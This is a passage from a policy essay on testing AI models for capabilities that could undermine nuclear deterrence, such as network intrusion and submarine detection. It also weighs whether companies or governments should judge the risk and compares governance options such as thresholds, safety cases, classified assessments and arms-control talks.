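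The true chance could be higher if the networks shared a flaw, or lower if each one used unfamiliar equipment. The models AISI tested could also make repeated attempts on the same range, while an attacker planning a nuclear strike might get only one.

The ranges are more useful for showing how fast hacking skill is improving. In April 2026, the best model sometimes finished an attack on a weakly defended network. By December, two models were consistently breaking into a hardened one. Officials who run a nuclear command system could reasonably respond by inspecting their networks sooner, even though they can't tell from any score how likely an attack is to succeed.

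### How rivals respond

Defenders also respond to new dangers in biology and hacking, by screening DNA orders or repairing software, and these responses usually make other people safer. A state that fears for its missiles may build decoys, but it may also prepare to launch on warning, which makes everyone less safe. The same model could therefore have opposite effects on stability, depending on what the rival does and, as shown earlier, on whether the rival has the model too.

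Publishing a test result can change the danger. Shevlane and colleagues warn that evidence of a new offensive capability could encourage investment in weapons programmes. They repeat a remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. A published score for how well a model finds missile launchers might encourage other states to develop the same ability, and the launchers' owner would also learn from it that they had become easier to find.

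It is still possible to compare what two rivals can do, despite these difficulties. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, Allison and Herzog (2025) attempt this for secret nuclear-weapons programmes. Their index is a state's ability to conceal such a programme minus the international community's ability to detect it. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, so the index begins at −30, with detection at an advantage. In their model, concealment then improves along an S-shaped curve driven by commercial AI, while detection improves in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis.

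A similar index could compare how well submarines hide with how well a rival can find them, although here better detection would be the source of danger. Suppose concealment stands at 50 and detection at 20, so the submarines lead by 30 points. If both sides get a model that adds 10 points to concealment and 10 to detection, the lead stays at 30. If only the searching side gets it, the lead falls to 20. A test of how well the model finds submarines would give the same score in both cases.

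Allison and Herzog call their index a heuristic and do not intend it to predict anything. They chose the starting values to reflect a consensus that detection is ahead, and the points do not correspond to anything an evaluator could count. A submarine index would have the same weakness, but it could still improve the debate because anyone who used it to claim that AI threatens submarines would also have to estimate how much AI will help submarines hide.

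### Submarine detection as a chain of four links

Even if both premises of the measurement argument are true, evaluators could test one part of a threat and estimate the rest. A state that wanted to find submarines with AI would have to succeed at research, signal processing, data fusion and fielding the system. The table shows how much evaluators could learn about each by testing a model.

| Link | What the state must achieve | What a model test could measure |
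|---|---|---|
| Research | Find a signal that gives submarines away and design a sensor for it | Skill at known problems in ocean physics, but not whether a usable signal exists |
| Signal processing | Separate the submarine's signal from noise | Detections and false alarms on recorded or simulated data |
| Data fusion | Combine reports from many sensors into a track | Performance in a simulated ocean |
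| Fielding | Build, install, maintain and protect the sensors, and act on what they find | Almost nothing |

Signal processing is the easiest link to test, although navies are unlikely to give a developer recordings of their missile submarines. Public data on other sounds might help test fusion. The organisation preparing to monitor the nuclear test-ban treaty uses machine learning to tell nuclear explosions from earthquakes, combining seismic data with underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. Missile submarines are harder to detect, however, because they are far quieter than nuclear explosions and their crews try to hide them.

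Fielding a military capability depends on shipyards, budgets and commanders. Allison and Herzog write that promising algorithms may go unused for years at agencies that verify nuclear agreements, because of commercial secrecy, slow validation, bureaucracy and governments' concerns about sovereignty. A navy preparing for war might move faster, but CSIS also expects institutional barriers to slow the adoption of AI in critical military systems.

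Suppose a test shows that a state using a model has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at signal processing. For each of the other three links, experts can only say that the chance of success is between 0.1 and 0.9, given that the links before it have worked. The chance that the whole system works is the product of all four chances, which could be as low as 0.6 × 0.1³ = 0.0006 (about one in 1,700) or as high as 0.6 × 0.9³ = 0.44.

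A better model would change this range very little. If the chance of success at signal processing rose to 0.9, the result would lie between 0.0009 and 0.66, and the upper end would still be 729 times the lower end. If experts instead learned the exact chance for one of the untested links, that ratio would fall to 81. A government that wanted to know whether its submarines were safe might therefore learn more from oceanographers and naval engineers than from another test of the model.

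The full range makes testing look somewhat less informative than it is, because the three unknown chances are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If experts could narrow each of them to between 0.3 and 0.7, the result would lie between 1.6 and 21 per cent. A government might consider even 1.6 per cent high enough to justify better protection for its submarines.

A low test score could be more informative than a high one. If the chance of success at signal processing were only 0.01, the whole system would have at most a 0.7 per cent chance of working. But a low score offers limited reassurance, because test results are lower bounds on a model's ability. Evaluators would have to try hard to bring out the model's abilities and check that no specialised software could do the job better.

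Testing more links would help only if evaluators could combine the results. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing the dangerous capabilities of language models, criticises existing evaluations because they often produce separate measurements that do not fit into a single profile. Scores for hacking, image analysis and scientific reasoning use different scales, and none of them measures the probability that a state will succeed.

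The measurement argument is therefore a good reason not to set a capability threshold for the risk to deterrence itself, but a much weaker reason not to test the skills that contribute to that risk. An evaluator can report scores on those skills without claiming to know how the skills would affect two nuclear rivals, and officials who know more about this could use the scores in their own assessment.

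### AI research as a proxy for military research

AI might suddenly speed up military research, but a test of a model's present skills would not show how fast a whole field was about to advance. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers weapons development, but the company currently measures only AI research. Measuring AI research is a sound substitute only if faster AI research reliably means faster military research.

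Some evidence suggests that abilities that depend entirely on computers improve together. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI calculated a similar doubling time for software engineering, 4.2 months, from the results of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems.

Allison and Herzog give a commercial reason to expect broad progress in science as well. Companies can sell a general-purpose model to more customers if it is good at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. A model intended for drug discovery may therefore acquire skills useful for weapons, even if nobody set out to teach them.

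CSIS notes that training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding. AI researchers can change a program, run it and measure the result on the same computer, but military research often requires physical experiments. Undersea sensing, for example, still needs sea trials.

Suppose that computer work takes 90 per cent of the time in AI research but only 40 per cent in sonar research, and that AI makes this work ten times faster. AI research would then go about 5.3 times faster overall, and sonar research only about 1.6 times faster. These shares are invented, but they show how the same improvement in AI could affect the two fields very differently. An evaluator who assumed that sonar research had accelerated as much as AI research would greatly overstate the danger to submarines.

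The proxy could also miss "spiky" AI. A developer that measured only how good its models were at AI research would have no warning that one was unremarkable in general but exceptionally good at separating faint sounds from ocean noise.

The speed of AI research is a reasonable early warning of progress in military technology but a poor measure of it. If AI research suddenly accelerated, governments would have good reason to look for similar changes in undersea sensing and missile defence, because the resulting models would probably be useful there too. But slow AI research would not be enough to reassure them that those technologies were also advancing slowly.

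Developers could check the proxy by regularly testing their models on published problems in ocean acoustics and radar engineering. If scores rose much faster or slower than progress in AI research, developers would need to track the military fields separately. Even then, the tests would not cover the parts of the research that require a ship.

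## Who should judge the risk and what could be done with the result

Even if evaluators measured every skill that might help one state disarm another, somebody would still have to decide what the scores meant for deterrence and what to do about them. Supporters of contextual treatment argue that AI companies should not make these decisions because they have no authority over international security, lack the classified information and expertise, and cannot restrain a government that uses their models. They add that a company might provoke a rival state by publishing an alarming result.

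Supporters of testing reply that the stakes are extreme and that developers see new capabilities before anyone else. Developers' decisions about releases, security and sales to governments also change which states have the most capable AI.

### Authority over international security

Pruet and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, state that AI companies "are not responsible for international security". A company that withheld a model because it might expose Chinese submarines would be deciding how large a military advantage the United States should seek. Voters did not choose its managers to make that decision, and the managers cannot negotiate with China for something in return.

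Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, raises a similar concern about chemical weapons. Anthropic had advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, and Sofi sees this as a sign that AI companies are taking on weapons-risk work without answering to the treaties and agencies that already exist for it.

But companies affect international security whether or not they have authority over it. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. UN Today gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public but shared with about 40 technology firms and some other institutions, without a mandate from any government. Releasing the model to everyone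 or to nobody would also have affected who could attack computer networks and who could defend them.

The OpenAI paper also gives companies an essential role in providing the technical foundations that national leaders will need. A company's lack of authority is a good reason for somebody else to make the final decision, but not for the company to avoid finding out what its model can do.

Governments could take over the decision. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes a system modelled on American aviation safety. Qualified third parties would have to test the most capable models, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Amodei wants to limit the government's power to these four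 risks and to protect companies from political favouritism.

His plan would cover a model that could break into a nuclear command network, but probably not one that only sped up research on undersea sensing, because finding submarines is not one of the other three risks.

A government might also be a biased judge. An American official who learned that a model could expose Chinese submarines might welcome the news, since damage limitation has long been American policy, whereas an aviation regulator wants no aircraft to crash. The government could then block the public release and give the model to its own navy. That would keep the model from China's navy but give China more reason to fear an American first strike.

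### Secrets and expertise

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), participants saw the same gap in expertise that Winter-Levy described. They thought it often left policymakers unable to write precise rules and developers unable to predict how their systems would behave in a nuclear crisis.

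Pruet and colleagues heard much the same from the 18 experts and officials they interviewed. None was confident they could predict AI's effect on international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

Developers also cannot get some of the missing information. A report by the think tank CNAS (2025) concludes that AI's effect on nuclear risk depends on what role people keep, whether an AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. The first two depend on how armed forces set up their systems, and armed forces are unlikely to share those details with developers.

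A navy knows where its submarines patrol but not what an unreleased model can do, which the model's developer can find out months before anyone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends that governments acquire enough expertise and access to check claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. Until they do, they will have no warning if a developer doesn't run the relevant tests.

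The warning may still come late. Pruet and colleagues, discussing whether AI will uncover state secrets, note that studying models already developed is not very useful on its own, because governments need time to prepare. A developer could give governments more time by testing a model during training or by forecasting what its next model will do.

This premise therefore supports sharing the work more than it supports leaving developers out. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration already share this work when they test models for knowledge of bomb design.

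### Governments as customers

A developer can train its public model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block them. These measures do little to stop a government that buys a version with different safeguards and runs it on a secure network where the developer cannot see the requests. A government that steals the weights can try to remove the safeguards.

Filters also have a problem with undersea sensing, because a request to separate a faint sound from ocean noise could come from a navy or from a biologist studying whales. A filter strict enough to block the navy would also block much harmless research.

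A government can also press a supplier to loosen its restrictions. The Federation of American Scientists illustrates the tension between industry and government with the February 2026 dispute in which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline over the company's safeguards.

Developers have more influence through their decisions about whom to sell to, when to release a model and how well to protect its weights. A refusal to sell achieves less the sooner a competitor catches up. If the nearest competitor is six months behind, a refusal delays the government by at most six months. On Pimpale's estimate, a network that could find submarines would take two to four years to build, so a six-month delay would add only an eighth to a quarter to that time. The same delay could matter much more for a model that finds software flaws, because a rival state could use the time to repair its nuclear networks.

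In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that he was not sure nuclear weapons would protect a country from an enemy with vastly better AI. Such AI might find ways to detect and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear systems, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepted that none of this may be feasible, but thought the stakes were too high to rely on that.

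He argued from the high stakes but did not propose a test. He was answering people who trust the nuclear deterrent to stop an autocracy from conquering other countries with AI, and his main remedy was for democracies to stay ahead in AI. He wanted them not to sell China advanced chips or chip-making tools, and he defended Anthropic's policy of supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies.

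*Policy on the AI Exponential* extends this into a coalition of democracies that share chips and deny them to adversaries. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. He hopes every country will eventually join. Until then, China would have good reason to see the coalition as an attempt to secure asymmetric access.

Amodei may be right that an autocracy with the same lead would be more dangerous. But a company that chooses its military customers to change the balance of power already has a policy on international security, so it can't easily argue that its models' effect on deterrence is entirely somebody else's concern.

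### Whether publication would provoke a rival

Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing a secret capability makes states safer, and they leave the question open. Their history of code-breaking suggests part of an answer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break widely used encryption. In 2015, before any such computer existed, the American standards agency announced a competition to design replacements. Publishing the method gave defenders decades to prepare.

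A developer that reported a danger to submarines could not count on having that much time. Publication helps most when the defender can respond, for instance with decoys, before anyone can exploit the result.

Keeping a technical discovery secret may also gain little time. British intelligence invented public-key cryptography, a way for strangers to exchange coded messages, and kept it secret for years, but outside researchers discovered it independently. A rival can test a model that is on general sale whether or not the developer publishes a score, so withholding the score conceals more when the rival cannot use the model.

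Withholding results selectively can also alarm a rival. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model endangers its submarines. If the developer publishes every reassuring result and withholds every alarming one, the rival can treat silence as proof of danger. If the developer also withholds half of the reassuring results, silence raises the rival's estimate to 18 per cent, because 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18. The estimate stays at 10 per cent only if the developer never publishes results of this kind.

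Before it runs the test, a developer therefore needs to decide what it will publish. It could avoid this signal by sending every score to the government and publishing none. But then a reassuring result could not reassure anyone abroad, and outsiders could not check the developer's work.

### Five arrangements and one imagined result

Developers and governments could organise the work in five main ways, which they could also combine.

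| Arrangement | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company threshold | A large jump in a tested skill before release | Who has the model and how rivals would respond | Delays, false alarms and a company making foreign policy |
| Component tests without a threshold | The same jump, and trends from one model to the next | The same context, and nobody has to act on the score | Specialist testers and the risk of alarming publicity |
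| Narrative section in a risk report | Access, likely reactions and remaining doubts | Skills that nobody measured and changes between reports | Staff time and the temptation to write vaguely |
| Classified government assessment | Performance on secret data about submarines and sensors | Models the government cannot test and many of a rival's defences | Scarce experts, and little public scrutiny |
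| Measures outside model testing | Weak points in nuclear systems, gaps in computing power and misunderstandings | A sudden advance in one model | Slow work and difficult negotiations |

A hypothetical example shows how they differ. Before releasing a new model, a developer finds that sonar engineers who use it finish the computer-based part of published research problems in a quarter of the usual time. Suppose that this kind of work takes up 40 per cent of the time spent on undersea sensing research and that the model does not speed up the rest. The research would then take 70 per cent as long (60 + 40/4), so ten years' work would take seven.

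#### A company threshold

The main advantage of a threshold is that it commits the developer to act before release, even under commercial pressure. Suppose the developer had decided in advance that a threefold acceleration on this test required stronger safeguards. The model makes the work four times faster, so the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards before release.

A threefold threshold would be hard to defend, however, because a model that just crosses it would have almost the same effect on a navy's research as one that falls just short. A threefold gain on the computer work makes the whole programme about 1.36 times faster, and even a fourfold gain makes it only about 1.43 times faster.

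The usual safeguards might also leave the US Navy with the model and China's navy without it. The developer could instead withhold the model from everyone, but that would work only until a competitor produced a similar one.

Amodei warns from Anthropic's experience that a company with a rigid list of safety requirements may devote 95 per cent of its compliance effort to those that matter very little, and that the list may omit some of the biggest risks. A threshold for submarine research, for example, could take up effort and still miss the real danger if that came from satellite images.

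#### Component tests without a threshold

The developer could run the same test, pass on the score and make no claim about submarines. A government oceanographer could then explain that sea trials and other physical work limit how much AI can speed up the programme. Even if the next model did the computer work eight times faster, the programme would still take 65 per cent of its original time. Knowing this, officials might pay less attention to the next score and more to which navies were booking research ships.

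Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting thought it hard to certify models in general because they are "spiky", meaning good at some tasks and poor at others. This is a reason to test particular skills repeatedly.

The weakness is that the developer could release the model the day after sending the score, before officials have time to respond. The developer could reduce this problem by promising to wait, perhaps for 30 days. It would not have to decide how much danger is too much, though the wait would give competitors a little time to catch up.

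#### A narrative section in risk reports

A developer could describe the finding in a report on the model's risks. It could explain that the model speeds up part of sonar research, that two allied navies have access, that a competitor will probably match it within eight months, and that nobody at the company knows whether submarines give off a signal that better sensors could detect.

Such a section would be more useful as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that safety cases make developers support each claim with evidence and state their assumptions and remaining uncertainties. Readers could then challenge an assumption, such as the eight months.

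The group also thinks safety cases are probably insufficient, because they affect only decisions that go through a developer. If university researchers published a better way to process sonar data, no company's report would have to cover it.

Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months, so a result that arrived just after one report might not appear for half a year. The company would be writing about its own customers, some of whom might forbid it to mention their contracts. Without the test, it would have no reason to discuss sonar research in a Risk Report.

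#### Classified government assessment

A navy could test the model in an isolated facility, using recordings of its own submarines. It might find that the model helps engineers work faster but cannot pick out a modern submarine, because no existing sensor records a usable signal. If the model did find the submarines, the navy could change its patrols or start work on better ways to hide them.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends something similar for AI that governments use within nuclear-related systems. Testers would examine each use separately to see whether the AI raises false alarms, whether an enemy could deceive it, and how well people and the AI perform together. Much of this work would be secret, so the government may need new ways for developers, operators and national laboratories to work together securely.

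The federation also mentions the threat to second-strike forces, but none of its five policy options includes testing models for the ability to find hidden weapons. The tests it recommends cover a government's own nuclear systems, and the government would have to extend them to models that might threaten another state's systems.

The results would be much more reliable for the navy's own submarines than for a rival's, because the navy knows less about the rival's noise and patrol routes. The rival could not inspect the assessment and might assume the worst. Citizens could not check whether their government had used the finding to protect its own submarines or to hunt for those of other countries.

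Leaders might also disbelieve the result. In a paper for the February meeting, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment writes that American aircraft detected radioactive traces from the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. Analysts disagreed about whether the traces came from a weapon, and President Truman apparently doubted long afterward that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A score on a sonar test is much weaker evidence than radioactive debris.

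#### Measures outside model testing

Governments could also make nuclear forces safer without learning what any particular model can do. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends fail-safe reviews, in which independent experts periodically examine a country's nuclear and related systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, through a misunderstanding or without permission. The organisation, which works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, thinks AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement remains central, and that experts can test a technology adequately before it is used.

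If a state that feared for its submarines put its land-based missiles on higher alert, a fault in its warning software could produce a false alarm. A fail-safe review might find that fault beforehand, though it would not help anyone detect the sonar result or make a submarine harder to find. It is one of the easiest measures to start because a government can order a review without a rival's consent.

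*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes further limits on AI in nuclear command. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American organisation that promotes arms control agreements. He says keeping a human in the loop is necessary but "insufficient". He wants armed forces to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent auditors to check them, and engineers to build in automatic "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

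These steps would not stop a navy from using AI to find submarines. Kimball's call for states to move away from prompt retaliation is more relevant to the sonar case, although a state would find it harder to give up launching on warning if it doubted its submarines would survive.

#### National computing indicators

Pruet and colleagues propose two indicators, National Inference Compute (a country's sustained AI output) and Compute Mobilization Latency (the delay before its government can use that output). One country can lead on the first while another leads on the second.

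Suppose country A can produce 100 units of output a day but needs 180 days to mobilise, while country B can produce 40 units a day and needs ten days. In a crisis that lasts 60 days, A produces nothing for its government and B produces 2,000 units. A's total output would catch up with B's only after about 293 days, when 100 × (*t* − 180) equals 40 × (*t* − 10). Anyone who compared only the countries' total computing power would wrongly conclude that A was stronger in the crisis.

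These indicators would suggest which government could first use the imagined sonar model on a large scale, but they would give little evidence about who could build and place the sensors.

#### Limits on hardware

States could also try to verify where advanced chips are and how many a rival has. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an American advocacy group, wants mandatory location verification for advanced chips and more intelligence collection on foreign AI. One way to verify location is to time a chip's coded reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds of the server's request must come from a chip no more than 300 kilometres away.

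This method can show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country, but not whether it is being used for sonar or medicine. Limits on the number of chips are also hard to set. Panda notes that inspectors know roughly how much plutonium or enriched uranium matters for a bomb, whereas the danger from computing power also depends on data, training methods and model design. If developers triple the efficiency of their algorithms each year, as in Anthropic's example, a fixed amount of computing power achieves nine times as much after two years, so a treaty would have to cut its limit to a ninth to keep the same effect.

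#### Talks between the United States and China

Kimball urged Trump and Xi to use their September 2026 summit to begin talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that after the meeting the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

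An incident channel could help if an AI system broke into a military network and the other side mistook the intrusion for the start of an attack. It would be less useful in the sonar case, which involves no incident to report. If Chinese officials asked whether an American model was helping to find their submarines, American officials would have strong reasons not to answer, and a denial would be hard to verify.

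In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) observe that states are investing heavily in AI because it can greatly increase their power. That gives each state a reason to refuse limits and to suspect that the other will cheat. This objection to arms control is much weaker against talks that set no limits and only help each side understand the other's nuclear precautions.

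Participants at the February meeting also doubted that governments could create an AI equivalent of the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. They preferred to begin with small agreements and regular exchanges between experts. Panda notes that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on a bargain: states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. If the United States wanted China to accept limits on AI for hunting submarines, it would probably have to accept similar limits, and its lead in AI would make that a major concession.
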